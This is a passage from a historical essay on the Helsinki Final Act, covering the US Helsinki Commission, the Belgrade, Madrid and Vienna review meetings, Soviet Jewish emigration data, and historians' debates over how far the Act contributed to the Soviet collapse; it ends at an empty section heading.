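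Fenwick and Senator Clifford Case, also a New Jersey Republican, proposed a commission to monitor compliance. The House passed the bill by 240 votes to 95, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *House Adopts Bill to Monitor Helsinki Agreement Compliance*. Ford's officials disliked the bill, and the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *S. 2679* (1976) records their advice to him. The State Department said it was already monitoring the Final Act. The budget office feared that the new body, with its own staff and no effective presidential control, could become "a forum for criticizing the actions of foreign governments". The Justice Department saw no legal obstacle, but thought it "somewhat anomalous" to set up a statutory monitor for a nonbinding declaration and none for human-rights agreements with a firmer legal basis. The budget office still advised Ford to sign because the bill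 had strong support in Congress, and he signed it on 3 June 1976.

The result was the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission. It had twelve members from Congress and three from the executive branch, a budget of $350,000 a year and the power to subpoena witnesses. The president had to send it a report every six months on how the signatories were behaving. The United States had not ratified the UN covenants, so an American politician who wanted to complain about a Soviet prisoner now had better means of doing so under the nonbinding Final Act than under the binding covenants.

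Henry Kissinger opposed the commission. The former US diplomat Yale Richmond writes that Kissinger had feared from the start that a focus on human rights would get in the way of security agreements with Moscow. When the commission set out on its first European tour in November 1976, he forbade its three executive-branch members to travel beyond Brussels, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Officials in Europe to Monitor, Evaluate Helsinki Accord*. The Soviet Union and five of its allies refused visas to the whole party, but the remaining members still visited 18 signatory states. The administration was collecting much the same information itself, so the quarrel was mainly about whether to do this in public. The Wilson Center's *From Global Politics to Human Rights*, a list of documents on the Belgrade meeting, includes three secret reports to Ford in 1976 on how governments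 were carrying out the Final Act.

The order of events complicates Thomas's chain, in which monitors come first and sponsors respond. The State Department was already objecting to the bill in January 1976, four months before Orlov announced his group. Soviet citizens did help create the American sponsor by talking to a visiting politician, and the Helsinki groups later supplied it with evidence.

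Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, wanted the publicity that Kissinger had avoided. According to *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025), a review of recent scholarship, the historian Andrei Zagorski dates the change to Belgrade, where Carter's delegation began to name individual victims openly instead of raising their cases in confidential bilateral talks. Carter chose Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, to lead the delegation, and included the commission's members and staff. He also sent Sakharov a telegram in his first weeks in office and received Vladimir Bukovsky, by then in exile, at the White House.

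Carter may have hardened the Soviet response, but he did not start it. The Wilson Center's list includes a party resolution on curtailing the activities of Orlov, Ginzburg and Mykola Rudenko dated 20 January 1977, the day Carter took office. The arrests followed in February, and police took Orlov the day after the KGB reported on the telegram.

In 1978 the publisher Robert Bernstein founded Helsinki Watch, a private group, with a $400,000 grant from the Ford Foundation. It first petitioned communist leaders directly. This achieved little, so it took its findings to Western politicians and journalists instead. In 1988 it joined with sister committees for other regions to form Human Rights Watch.

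### Snyder's network

Sarah Snyder argues that the monitors and their supporters formed a single network across the Iron Curtain, and that the network helped to end the Cold War. In *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, Badalassi and Snyder write that the monitors worked closely with sympathetic politicians, diplomats and activists, and gained more support in the West when they were arrested. The follow-up meetings then gave everyone involved a reason to continue.

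There is plenty of evidence of contact between Western governments, independent thinkers in the region and private organisations. Western embassies sent home many reports on whether governments were keeping the humanitarian provisions, and US embassies in the region began assigning diplomats to keep in touch with independent thinkers, according to the Atlantic Council. The first paper that the Helsinki Commission received on its European tour came from William Korey of the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith and dealt with Soviet emigration policy. In December 1977 the State Department wrote to Rabbi Alexander Schindler, who chaired a conference of major American Jewish organisations, with news of the working groups in Belgrade. The letter refers to an earlier one (American Jewish Archives, 1977). American scientists formed their own network, the Committee of Concerned Scientists, which defended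 Soviet colleagues and grew to 4,000 members.

It is harder to show that the network had power of its own. Zagorski notes that private organisations never gained direct access to the CSCE process and had to work through Western governments. Badalassi and Snyder say that such organisations received permission to attend the official discussions in Vienna in 1986. Both accounts can be right, because attending discussions is different from being able to file a complaint that a government has to answer.

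Snyder's case is stronger on the network's durability. Douglas Selvage, using the files of the Warsaw Pact's security services, found that the KGB and its East German counterpart had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc by 1982, but could not destroy the network because half of it was in the West, where people went on lobbying. Selvage adds a second reason, that the communist governments still needed Western economic help, which has little to do with activists.

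### What a review date did

The Final Act had promised one follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, and left any later ones undecided. Diplomats spent eight weeks in the summer of 1977 arguing about the rules for Belgrade. They agreed that the meeting would begin by reviewing how each state had carried out the Final Act, and that it could not adjourn until every state had agreed on the time and place of the next one. The consensus rule still protected governments from formal censure, but they could not end the meeting without agreeing to another review.

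Eastern governments prepared for Belgrade by settling cases. The Helsinki Commission collected the changes country by country:

- Bulgaria had resolved 24 divided-family cases by February 1977, against two in the whole of 1974.
- Czechoslovakia settled 13 of its 20 outstanding cases involving children with relatives in the United States, and announced an amnesty for people who had left after the Soviet invasion of 1968. The commission thought the amnesty largely cosmetic.
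- East Germany let more than a dozen dissidents leave in late August 1977, five of them straight from prison.
- Poland amnestied five workers still in prison after the strikes of 1976, and eleven members of KOR.
- The Soviet Union announced a cut in the price of an exit visa from 300 rubles to 200. It had been 400 at the end of 1975. Emigrants to Israel still paid another 500 for losing their citizenship.

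The commission wanted Helsinki to look worthwhile, so its judgement that the Belgrade meeting caused these changes should be treated with some caution. Romania is a good test because there are figures for before, during and after the meeting. Jewish emigration from Romania to Israel rose considerably in September, October and November 1977, as the meeting opened. But over the twelve months from April 1977, it was 1,470 lower than in the year before. The government seems to have been improving its record for the meeting. After the meeting closed, five Warsaw Pact governments became less willing to settle family cases than they had been in the year before it.

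Romania also settled cases around President Nicolae Ceaușescu's state visits to Britain and the United States, so the Belgrade meeting worked partly because it set a date on which a government wanted to look good. The follow-up meetings provided such dates even when relations were too bad for state visits.

At Belgrade, the Americans named six Soviet citizens: Orlov, Ginzburg, Shcharansky, Mykola Rudenko, Tykhy and the Jewish activist Iosif Begun. Soviet delegates objected that mentioning them was interference in internal affairs. They then attacked racism and economic injustice in the West, and so tacitly conceded, in the commission's view, that one signatory could criticise another's conduct at home. This was a change in diplomatic practice, though the closing document mentioned no violations.

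At Madrid the American delegation named 119 people or families, 103 of them in Soviet cases. A wider range of NATO and neutral governments joined the criticism, and Soviet delegates reacted with more resignation than they had at Belgrade. Meanwhile, their government imprisoned more than 500 people for activities connected with the Helsinki commitments. The commission admits that naming victims did little for most of them, although activists kept asking for it.

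The Madrid meeting produced a more exact text. In the Final Act, governments had promised to handle family cases as quickly as possible, and at Madrid they promised to decide them within six months. They also agreed to set fees in relation to average monthly income and not to take away an applicant's job, housing or benefits. Such promises are easier to monitor, since anyone can check whether a case was decided within six months.

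The Vienna meeting, which ran from November 1986 to January 1989, produced much larger concessions. Governments agreed to decide family-reunification cases normally within three months and to respect their citizens' right to monitor how the promises were being kept. Orlov had been sent to a labour camp for such monitoring. They also set up a standing procedure, the human dimension mechanism, under which any state could ask another for information about a case and was entitled to a reply. It could then demand a meeting between the two governments, inform all the other signatories, and raise the matter at a conference. Governments no longer had to wait three or four years for the next review to make a complaint, but individuals and private organisations could not use the procedure themselves.

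By then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Oliver Bange, another historian whose work Pap reviews, argues that the Soviet leadership traded human-rights concessions for progress in the military talks. If so, the review meetings gave Western governments a place to make the trade, but the Soviets were willing to make it because their own policy had changed.

### Emigration as a measure

The number of Jews the Soviet Union allowed to leave each year is the best yearly data on any promise in the Final Act. Other people also wanted to emigrate, but American organisations counted Jewish emigrants closely. Most of the figures below come from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, as cited in reports such as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go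 to Israel*. The figures for 1974–77, 1980 and 1983 are rounded.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Helsinki process | US–Soviet relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | 34,733 | Talks begin | Détente |
| 1974 | about 20,600 | | Congress ties trade to emigration |
| 1975 | about 13,200 | Final Act | Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1976 | about 14,300 | Moscow group; US commission | |
| 1977 | about 16,700 | Belgrade opens | Carter takes office |
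| 1978 | 28,858 | Belgrade closes | Arms talks continue |
| 1979 | 51,320 | | Arms treaty; invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1980 | about 21,500 | Madrid opens | US grain embargo |
| 1981 | 9,447 | Madrid | Martial law in Poland |
| 1982 | 2,688 | Madrid | |
| 1983 | about 1,300 | Madrid closes | Korean airliner shot down |
| 1984 | 896 | | |
| 1985 | 1,140 | | Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 914 | Vienna opens | |
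| 1987 | 8,155 | Vienna | Missile treaty |
| 1988 | 18,965 | Vienna | |
| 1989 | 71,196 | Vienna closes | |

The table's figures for 1973–88 add up to almost exactly 245,000 emigrants, in line with an independent count. *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2019) puts the total for 1970–88 at about 291,000, of whom roughly 46,000 left before 1973.

Emigration did not consistently rise during review meetings and fall between them, as it should have if the meetings drove it. Belgrade partly fits that pattern. Monthly departures rose from an average of about 1,150 in 1976 to about 1,800 during the meeting, by the Helsinki Commission's count, but they kept climbing after it closed and peaked in 1979, when no review meeting was in session. During the three years of the Madrid meeting, emigration fell by more than nine-tenths, even though the Soviet Union faced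 its most persistent public criticism in the CSCE up to that time. Moscow had also shown in 1973, before there was a Final Act, that it could let large numbers leave.

The state of Soviet relations with Washington explains more. Emigration was high during détente, rose again while the two governments were negotiating an arms treaty, collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan and recovered with Gorbachev's diplomacy. But the timing does not fit perfectly. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the National Conference's researchers concluded that the Soviet leadership had decided in the summer of 1979, months before the invasion, to cut emigration.

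Trade pressure has a more mixed record. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Congress passed in December 1974, withheld normal tariffs from communist countries that restricted emigration. Its supporters credit it with getting many tens of thousands of Jews out of the Soviet Union, but emigration fell by about a third in 1975. They can reasonably reply that the hope of having the trade restriction lifted encouraged Moscow to let more people leave in 1978–79. In that case, though, Moscow was responding to a possible reward under a binding American law rather than to embarrassment over a nonbinding promise.

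So Helsinki pressure probably had little effect on the yearly totals. It seems to have mattered more for fees, family cases and well-known individuals, where Moscow could make concessions without giving up much.

### What happened to the prisoners

Of the six people the Americans named at Belgrade, five were eventually freed. None of them owed his freedom to a review meeting alone, and in three cases the United States had to give something in return. Ginzburg left in 1979 in an exchange for two Soviet spies. Shcharansky crossed into West Berlin in February 1986 in another exchange. Orlov got out that October as part of the deal that ended a dispute over an American journalist arrested in Moscow. Tykhy died in custody in 1984. Rudenko and Begun had to wait for the general release of political prisoners in 1987.

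Being named probably still helped Ginzburg, Shcharansky and Orlov, because governments bargain for prisoners they have heard of. But the release of a famous prisoner could also hide a lack of wider change. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* reported that only 914 Soviet Jews emigrated in the year Shcharansky was released, and that the authorities repeatedly refused people who had been waiting for years.

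For the Madrid cases, the commission says only that the authorities had released "a small number" or let them emigrate by late 1983. Its list also includes about a dozen people described as formerly imprisoned, but it doesn't show whether they were released early or served their full sentences. Some well-known dissidents left the Soviet Union during the Belgrade meeting, including the physicist Valentin Turchin and the defence lawyer Dina Kaminskaya, whose departures made them safe but also rid the KGB of two capable opponents.

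### A Cold War weapon

Critics objected that the sponsors cared about human rights mainly when communists violated them. Helsinki Watch faced this charge early on, since it watched only the Soviet bloc. In 1981 its founders responded by setting up Americas Watch, which criticised US support for abusive governments in Central America. The NAACP, the largest US civil-rights organisation, used the Final Act to argue that a country demanding human rights abroad should deal with racial discrimination at home.

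The names raised at Madrid also reflect American interests. Eighteen of the 119 were Jewish activists or people who had been refused permission to emigrate, and six were Soviet citizens married to Americans. Both groups had relatives or organised supporters in the United States. The list describes one person as a Crimean Tatar activist and nobody as a spokesman for the Meskhi, who had also appealed through the Moscow group. People with supporters in Washington clearly had a better chance of being named, though the Jewish cases may also have been raised more often because they were unusually well documented.

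Defenders of the sponsors can accept this and still argue that no one else would have done the work. The United Nations, which had no rivalry with Moscow, had left the Initiative Group's letters unanswered. Kissinger wanted better relations with the Soviet leaders and tried to keep the subject quiet. Members of Congress had voters who cared about Lithuania or Soviet Jews, and a hostile superpower to criticise, so they had reasons to keep reading reports from Moscow year after year. Their motives do not make the reports less accurate. When an interviewer asked Fenwick in 1977 whether the commission was provocative, she replied that the Soviet government had itself signed a text promising its citizens these rights.

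The monitors seem to have accepted the bargain, since they kept asking for publicity even when it was not freeing prisoners. But a sponsor's interests could also work against them. Hostility to Moscow kept American politicians attentive in the early 1980s, while the collapse of trade and arms talks left Soviet leaders with less to lose by ignoring them.

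## Why Soviet leaders kept the promise and what Gorbachev did with it

Leonid Brezhnev wanted the Helsinki conference more than any Western leader did. A war veteran, he had put peace at the centre of his plan to rebuild the Soviet system's legitimacy at home and abroad. The plan was to end in a summit where the leaders of Europe and North America would accept the results of the Second World War. "If Helsinki is held, then I can die," he said. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan quotes the remark in an H-Diplo roundtable on his book about the Final Act. Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020) reproduces the roundtable.

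Hotta (2026), in *Towards a Pan-European Security*, finds that the Soviet Union at first wanted only a general declaration confirming Europe's borders and governments. By 1974, when the United States recognised East Germany, Moscow had most of this through other agreements. Hotta concludes that historians still cannot fully explain why the Kremlin kept insisting on a summit. Morgan argues that Brezhnev had staked too much on it to give it up. He sent some of his most senior diplomats to the talks, while Western governments often sent junior ones to signal that they could walk away.

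His impatience weakened his negotiators. Once the NATO delegations saw that Moscow wanted a quick agreement, they waited, and the Soviets conceded one point after another. The Soviets also missed chances to embarrass the NATO governments. Morgan notes that when the West demanded freedom to emigrate, they could have demanded freedom to immigrate, which no NATO government was likely to grant.

### A calculated risk

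Morgan rejects the popular story that Soviet leaders signed a human-rights agreement without realising what it might do to them. Communist officials were worrying about "ideological subversion" through Basket III before the talks began. The Soviet Union ratified the two UN human-rights covenants ahead of the Western states, hoping to gain a moral advantage in the negotiations. Brezhnev and his supporters in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, reasoned that state sovereignty would protect them whatever they conceded, and that they would have to carry out only the parts that suited them. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, called internal affairs and laws "a boundary at the gate of each state", where others had to stop.

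Morgan therefore describes the signature as a calculated risk, not a trap. The leaders understood the terms but misjudged the chance of being held to them. Arie Bloed, a long-time observer of the CSCE, likewise says that Moscow miscalculated when it relied on the sovereignty clauses (Bloed (2023), in *Book Review The Final Act*). According to the publisher's summary of historian Yuliya von Saal's *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, the Kremlin underestimated the explosive power of the human-rights provisions. Both judgements are compatible with Morgan's view that the leaders understood what they were signing.

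Anatoly Adamishin worked on the preparations at the Soviet foreign ministry and spent two months with the delegation in Geneva. In *The Final Act*, Adamishin (2005) doubts that the Politburo underestimated the danger. He argues that its conservative majority must have seen such an obvious threat but kept quiet because Brezhnev was the conference's patron. But he also writes that the hard-liners' aides read the text carefully only after the signing, and were alarmed to find Principle VII and the provisions on information and divided families. Perhaps their superiors had understood the text's general direction without studying the clauses.

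Hard-liners unofficially planned to quietly ignore the unwelcome provisions, which seemed possible because the obligations were moral and political, not legal. The Final Act's nonbinding status thus made it easier for Soviet leaders to tolerate a text that many of them disliked.

### Tied to the text

Rhetorical entrapment occurs when a government cannot openly reject a promise because it has used that promise to justify itself. The government first claims credit for the agreement. When critics later quote the text, it can dispute their reading or arrest them, but it cannot reject the text without also rejecting what it claimed as an achievement.

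Soviet leaders claimed a great deal of credit for the Final Act. The Soviet press printed it in full and celebrated it. The party newspaper *Pravda* announced that the Enlightenment's search for perpetual peace had culminated in Helsinki. The Politburo, the government and the presidium of the Soviet parliament praised the results in a joint document. In 1977 the Soviet Union adopted a new constitution that, according to Morgan, included the ten principles. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy who introduces the roundtable, says this was deliberate.

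The Soviet government wrote the Final Act's principles into its constitution in the same year that police arrested Orlov for monitoring the Act. The list included human rights as well as non-intervention, but the constitution presented these as principles of international relations, so a Soviet citizen could probably not have relied on them in court. Official media stressed borders and sovereignty, and Adamishin recalls that journalists kept putting "human rights" in inverted commas, with "so-called" in front.

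A simple inequality describes the choice that Soviet leaders faced after signing. A government keeps a promise on the books as long as

R > p × D

where R is the value of the recognition that the promise brings, p is the chance that someone will hold the government to it, and D is the damage if that happens. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | R | p | D | p × D | Keep the promise? |
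| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature, with no monitors | 10 | 5% | 60 | 3 | Yes |
| Monitors and sponsors at work | 10 | 25% | 60 | 15 | No |
| Most monitors in prison | 10 | 15% | 60 | 9 | Yes |
| Monitors at work, but more to lose by leaving | 20 | 25% | 60 | 15 | Yes |
| A leader who wants many of the same reforms | 10 | 25% | 12 | 3 | Yes |

When the government signs, the promise seems to carry little risk. Then monitors start to collect evidence, and sponsors raise it at review meetings. The wording has not changed, but p has risen from 5 to 25 percent. The expected damage is now 15, which exceeds the value of recognition, 10, so a government that had foreseen this would not have signed.

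The government can still avoid renouncing the promise by lowering p again, which is roughly what the KGB did when it arrested members of the Helsinki groups. Or it may find that R has grown since it signed, because it has boasted about the agreement, copied it into its constitution and come to expect further benefits from it. Rhetorical entrapment is the part of this increase that comes from the boasting.

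For most of the decade after Helsinki, the Soviet government left its promise formally in place without obeying it. Adamishin and his colleagues often asked themselves why they should continue with a process that brought only problems, since the inviolability of frontiers was already secure. R also has to mean what a government would lose by leaving now, not what it gained by signing.

The Belgrade and Madrid meetings tested this. Soviet delegates stonewalled at Belgrade but did not walk out. The Madrid meeting almost ended with either a purely formal document or a statement that the parties had failed to agree. Adamishin concluded from his frequent contacts with Gromyko that the minister might accept a statement of failure. This alarmed him because it could have wrecked the European disarmament conference that Moscow had wanted for several years. He went behind Gromyko's back to Anatoly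 Blatov, an aide to Yuri Andropov, who had moved from the KGB to lead the party. Gromyko changed his position, the Madrid meeting reached agreement, and the disarmament conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984.

Morgan argues that the Soviet Union refused to leave because the regime had tied its legitimacy so closely to the Final Act that it could not easily repudiate the agreement. He adds that the communist governments sometimes felt compelled to honour it in part, citing the East German exit approvals of 1984, though these may have had more to do with money. Adamishin's story only partly supports him. It shows officials considering the consequences of failure and deciding to stay, but what worried them was losing a military conference. Fear of embarrassment may also have mattered, but the story contains less evidence of it than of an ordinary diplomatic bargain.

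### The officials who wanted to be held to it

Anatoly Kovalev, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, hoped that the Final Act would change his own country. He wanted "to reform the Soviet Union and humanize the socialist system", according to Morgan's book, as quoted by Jonathan Hunt, another roundtable contributor. Gromyko had paired Kovalev with Igor Zemskov, a deputy of the opposite outlook who ran the preparations in Moscow. Adamishin says that the hardest part of his own work was getting orthodox officials to approve Kovalev's liberal touches.

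A few of Brezhnev's advisers shared this aim. They thought the country needed democratic reforms for its own sake and that foreign policy could help bring them about. They told Brezhnev that the West would never sign without something on human rights. Adamishin believes they were right, but the argument was also convenient, since it let them present a reform they favored as a condition for the summit Brezhnev wanted.

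The party punished Kovalev mildly after Helsinki by denying him a seat on its Central Committee. But he stayed in the foreign ministry, took over the delegation in Madrid, and spoke at the Vienna review meeting as first deputy foreign minister. Adamishin became a deputy foreign minister in 1986, with human rights among his responsibilities. He writes that officials then stopped putting the words "human rights" in inverted commas. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, could therefore draw on diplomats who knew the text and had wanted to apply it for ten years. They were already reformers when they negotiated the Final Act, but it gave them a cause inside the ministry.

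More surprisingly, Morgan counts Andropov among those who hoped that the provisions on freer movement would push the country towards reform. Zubok says that Andropov thought Soviet society would not be ready for such openness for at least another decade. Andropov could have hoped for reform and still spent years arresting monitors. He may have wanted the party to control reform from above, and the Helsinki groups were not under its control.

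Much of this account comes from people with a reason to tell it this way. In a review of Adamishin's later memoir, the Carnegie Endowment (2018) notes his strong support for Gorbachev's policies, including giving Soviet citizens the rights promised in Helsinki. In *Russia and Europe*, Kovalev (1995) calls the Final Act's Soviet supporters "renovationists" who helped bring the concept of human rights to the country. Both men wrote after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it was flattering to have been an early reformer. Kovalev's exclusion from the Central Committee is better evidence, because it suggests that hard-liners already saw him as a reformer in the 1970s.

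### Gorbachev's reforms

Bond (2025), in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*, describes the first decade of review meetings as unproductive and says that communist governments took their commitments seriously only after Gorbachev came to power. This leaves open whether the Final Act influenced Gorbachev or merely suited him. Morgan writes that the Act was only a piece of paper, that Gorbachev could have ignored it, and that Gorbachev might well have followed the same policies without the conference. But Morgan claims that the Act reinforced Gorbachev's convictions and helped him argue with hard-liners.

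Gottfried Niedhart, the most critical of the roundtable's reviewers, questions whether Gorbachev was even thinking of Helsinki when he signed the missile treaty with Ronald Reagan, and suspects that economic weakness mattered more. Zubok calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history". If that is right, the promise was fulfilled years later because it was still in place when a leader who wanted to use it happened to come to power, not because its influence had slowly grown.

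Morgan's claim is easiest to judge reform by reform. Gorbachev freed hundreds of political prisoners, and he told conservative colleagues that the Soviet Union could not have a real détente with the West unless it released dissidents and opened up its society. He could have made this argument about Western opinion without the Final Act, although the Act had helped Western governments make an issue of the prisoners for ten years. Von Saal's article *The Helsinki process and the disintegration of the Soviet Union* (2014) goes further, tracing the amnesty, the end of persecution and the new policies on information and emigration back to the Helsinki process, which she says also gave these changes legitimacy. Her claim about legitimacy is easier to accept than her claim about their origin.

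The clearest case of Gorbachev citing the Final Act is the decision to stop jamming foreign radio. He told the Politburo that Basket III obliged the Soviet Union to stop, although the passage on broadcasting expresses only a hope. His predecessors had continued jamming despite the same passage. He probably already wanted to stop and found the Final Act a useful argument for doing so.

Thomas's theory depends on reformers having won arguments by pointing to the commitment, and this comes close. But a general secretary rarely loses an argument in his own Politburo, so Gorbachev's use of this one does not show that it changed anyone's mind. The Soviet Union did not stop jamming completely until 1988. Adamishin calls the practice shameful and costly, and lists its end among the concessions that helped the Vienna meeting succeed. Gorbachev therefore also had financial and diplomatic reasons to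 end it.

The timing suggests that the CSCE may have influenced Gorbachev's decision to relax travel restrictions. He decided to do so unilaterally after a 1986 CSCE meeting on human contacts in Bern failed to reach agreement, and the Soviet government added new provisions to its entry and exit rules that year. The meeting had brought the subject to his attention but had given him no new commitment to carry out. Jewish emigration nevertheless stayed very low in 1986 and began to recover only in 1987.

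Gorbachev ordered the army to comply with the CSCE's confidence-building measures, such as giving notice of large manoeuvres, over the objections of the chief of the general staff. He might have wanted a more open army anyway, but in this case the CSCE texts determined what he ordered it to do.

The best evidence that the Helsinki process changed Soviet decisions, rather than just supplying the language for them, comes from the Soviet bid to host a CSCE human-rights conference in Moscow. The new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed it at Vienna in 1986. Western governments were sceptical and attached conditions, including the release of all political prisoners and more exit permits. In the summer of 1988, the British were still complaining about political prisoners and the abuse of psychiatry.

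Gorbachev's government now needed the other signatories' approval to host the conference, and they could withhold it until he did more. Without the CSCE there would have been no conference to host, but the Soviet leadership had chosen to ask for it, so Gorbachev had brought much of this pressure on himself. The Vienna meeting finally approved the conference for 1991. Von Saal argues that the new leaders and Soviet society then used the plan and the other Vienna commitments to press for further democratisation.

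The Final Act could also work against Gorbachev. In 1990 he tried to slow German reunification by arguing for a pan-European approach, which he said was closer to the spirit of the CSCE. But the Final Act also allowed states to change their borders peacefully and choose their own alliances, and he eventually accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Niedhart thinks money decided the negotiations, since Helmut Kohl's government in Bonn had it and Moscow needed it. Both the money and the Final Act could have mattered, because the Act gave Gorbachev a respectable way to describe a concession he had other reasons to make.

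That same year, the Russian republic's supreme court cleared Orlov. In 1978, the judges had treated his letters about abuses as slanderous fabrications meant to weaken the Soviet state. The court now found that the letters criticized particular agencies and leaders "regarding the noncompliance with specific points of international agreements on human rights", in the National Security Archive's translation. It held that this was not anti-Soviet agitation, because Orlov had not intended to undermine the state.

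This was a remarkable reversal, but the court ruled only that a citizen could complain about broken promises without committing a crime. It did not enforce the Final Act by requiring the government to keep those promises. The phrase "international agreements" also covers the UN covenants. The ruling came four years after Orlov left the country, so it was a result of the reforms and could not have helped cause them.

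The Moscow conference opened in September 1991, shortly after hard-liners failed to overthrow Gorbachev and while the Soviet Union was already breaking up. In the closing document, the participating governments declared human-rights commitments to be "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating states" and not exclusively internal affairs. They thereby gave up the protection that Brezhnev had counted on when he signed the Final Act. But the new document, like the Final Act, was not legally binding. In 2007 Vladimir Putin returned to the position that foreign efforts to promote human rights and democracy were interference in internal affairs.

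## How much of the collapse the Final Act explains

In 1989 and early 1990, communist parties lost their monopoly on power in all six of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Kalinovsky (2017), in *New Histories of the End of the Cold War*, sorts the standard English-language explanations into five groups. Some historians credit the United States, for confronting Moscow or for being willing to negotiate. Others credit Gorbachev and his colleagues, the politics of the German question, or long-term economic problems such as Eastern Europe's debts to the West. Historians in the newest group study activists and international networks alongside diplomats, and most work on the Helsinki effect belongs to this group.

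### The historians' positions

Thomas makes the biggest claim, that the Helsinki norms helped bring about the changes of 1989 and helped make them largely peaceful and democratic. He is a constructivist, which means he holds that shared ideas about proper conduct can change what governments do. He offers his account as an alternative to realism, which explains international politics by power and material interests. Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* supports part of Thomas's account by arguing that activists made human rights a central subject of East–West diplomacy.

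Press accounts often make an even stronger claim. *How the Helsinki Accords helped end communism* (2025), a fiftieth-anniversary column in the National Post, appeared under the line that the accords "forced the Soviets to honour human rights". That claim is hard to reconcile with the arrests and the collapse in emigration during the Madrid meeting.

In the roundtable that Diplomatizzando reproduces, Morgan writes that the Final Act shaped "both the speed and the manner" of the Soviet order's collapse but was not its primary cause. He also writes that the Charter of Paris, which the CSCE states adopted in November 1990, drew directly on the text of the Final Act. He calls the Charter the closest thing the Cold War had to a final peace treaty.

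Niedhart sees the Final Act as a catalyst. He points out that Western governments had worked out their strategy for transforming the East before the conference, and he doubts that anyone can isolate a Helsinki effect from détente as a whole. His position is closer to Morgan's than the tone of their exchange suggests, because a catalyst still speeds up change. They differ mainly over how much the Act did so, and neither offers a way to measure it.

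Zubok complains of "Helsinkiphilia" among theorists of international relations. He says some people who grew up under the Soviet regime, himself included, remain sceptical, particularly about the impact of human-rights activists. He attributes the rapid collapse to Gorbachev's badly designed reforms, which destabilised the state, rather than to the Final Act that Brezhnev signed.

Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union, goes further in *Uncivil Society* (2009), with a contribution by Jan Gross. In the passage that Far Outliers' *1989* (2023) reprints, he accuses most analysts of fixating on the opposition, and likens this to the long search for the bourgeoisie that supposedly caused the French Revolution. He concludes that "civil society" was more a consequence of 1989 than a cause. In his view, the communist establishment brought down its own system by borrowing from the West, failing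 to repay and borrowing again, though he treats Poland as the one exception.

Timothy Garton Ash, who had reported on the revolutions as they happened, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Kotkin has much to say about communism's failure but spoils it by reducing 1989 to an implosion. His complaint is fair, because an insolvent government can last for years if nobody protests in the streets.

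Some conservatives think the historians have overlooked Ronald Reagan. Francis Sempa, reviewing Morgan's book, argues that geopolitics decided the outcome. He lists Reagan's arms build-up, American and Saudi use of the oil price against the Soviet economy, and help, coordinated with the Vatican, for Poland's Solidarity trade union.

The most substantial recent work on the dissidents is Benjamin Nathans's *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* (2024), which won a Pulitzer Prize. When asked whether the dissidents succeeded, Nathans first described three views held by others, according to Miami University's *An Award-Winning Historian Reframes Soviet Dissent*. Some see the dissidents as freedom fighters who liberated their society. Others, mostly in Russia, say they helped bring down a great system. A third group thinks they got a lot of press in the 1970s but contributed little to the collapse.

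In an interview with the Sakharov Foundation about the book, Nathans says the dissidents played a significant part in "the hollowing out of the legitimacy of the Soviet regime", which made the system "exceptionally brittle". He is describing the whole movement, which began ten years before the Final Act, so Helsinki could deserve only part of the credit. The collapse also required another cause, since brittleness alone would not have brought the system down.

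### The years without monitors

The Moscow group had disbanded two and a half years before Gorbachev took office in March 1985. By then the security services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc, and the CIA saw little prospect of its recovery. The Soviet monitors therefore did not push Gorbachev into power. Anyone who thinks they helped cause the collapse has to explain how their influence lasted through those years.

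Their supporters abroad could have done it, because communist governments still needed Western loans and arms agreements. According to Pap, Douglas Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage". But linkage does not explain the change in Soviet policy, since Western complaints about dissidents achieved very little between 1982 and 1985.

The loss of legitimacy that Nathans describes may also help explain the collapse. The University of Pittsburgh's *The World of Soviet Dissidents* puts the movement at around a thousand active participants. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, who first knew the Soviet Union as an exchange student in Moscow, recalls in a London Review of Books review of Nathans that the dissidents' opinions tended to be unpopular with their fellow citizens. The dissidents therefore probably did not win over the public. But millions of people heard their reports on foreign radio,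 and those listeners could stop believing the government without coming to like its critics. It is hard to say how many did, because there are no reliable opinion polls from the period.

The Helsinki monitors are a more concrete link between the Final Act and the collapse. Levko Lukianenko, a founder of the Ukrainian Helsinki group, was freed in 1988 and drafted Ukraine's declaration of independence in August 1991. Zviad Gamsakhurdia, who helped found the Georgian group, became Georgia's first elected president the same year. Both owed some of their standing to their record as dissidents. But Lukianenko had already served fifteen years for advocating Ukrainian secession before he joined the Helsinki group, so he would probably have been a national figure without it.

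The gap matters less in Czechoslovakia and Poland. Charter 77 kept working throughout the 1980s, and Solidarity survived underground after General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981. In a book that Kalinovsky reviews, Gregory Domber concludes that Poles themselves did most to keep the resistance going, with help from foreign trade unions, the Catholic church and private organisations. The US government supplied a significant part of the private organisations' money. Solidarity had grown out of strikes, and its foreign supporters did not need the Final Act to justify helping it, so its survival is little evidence either way about Helsinki's influence.

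### Comparing countries

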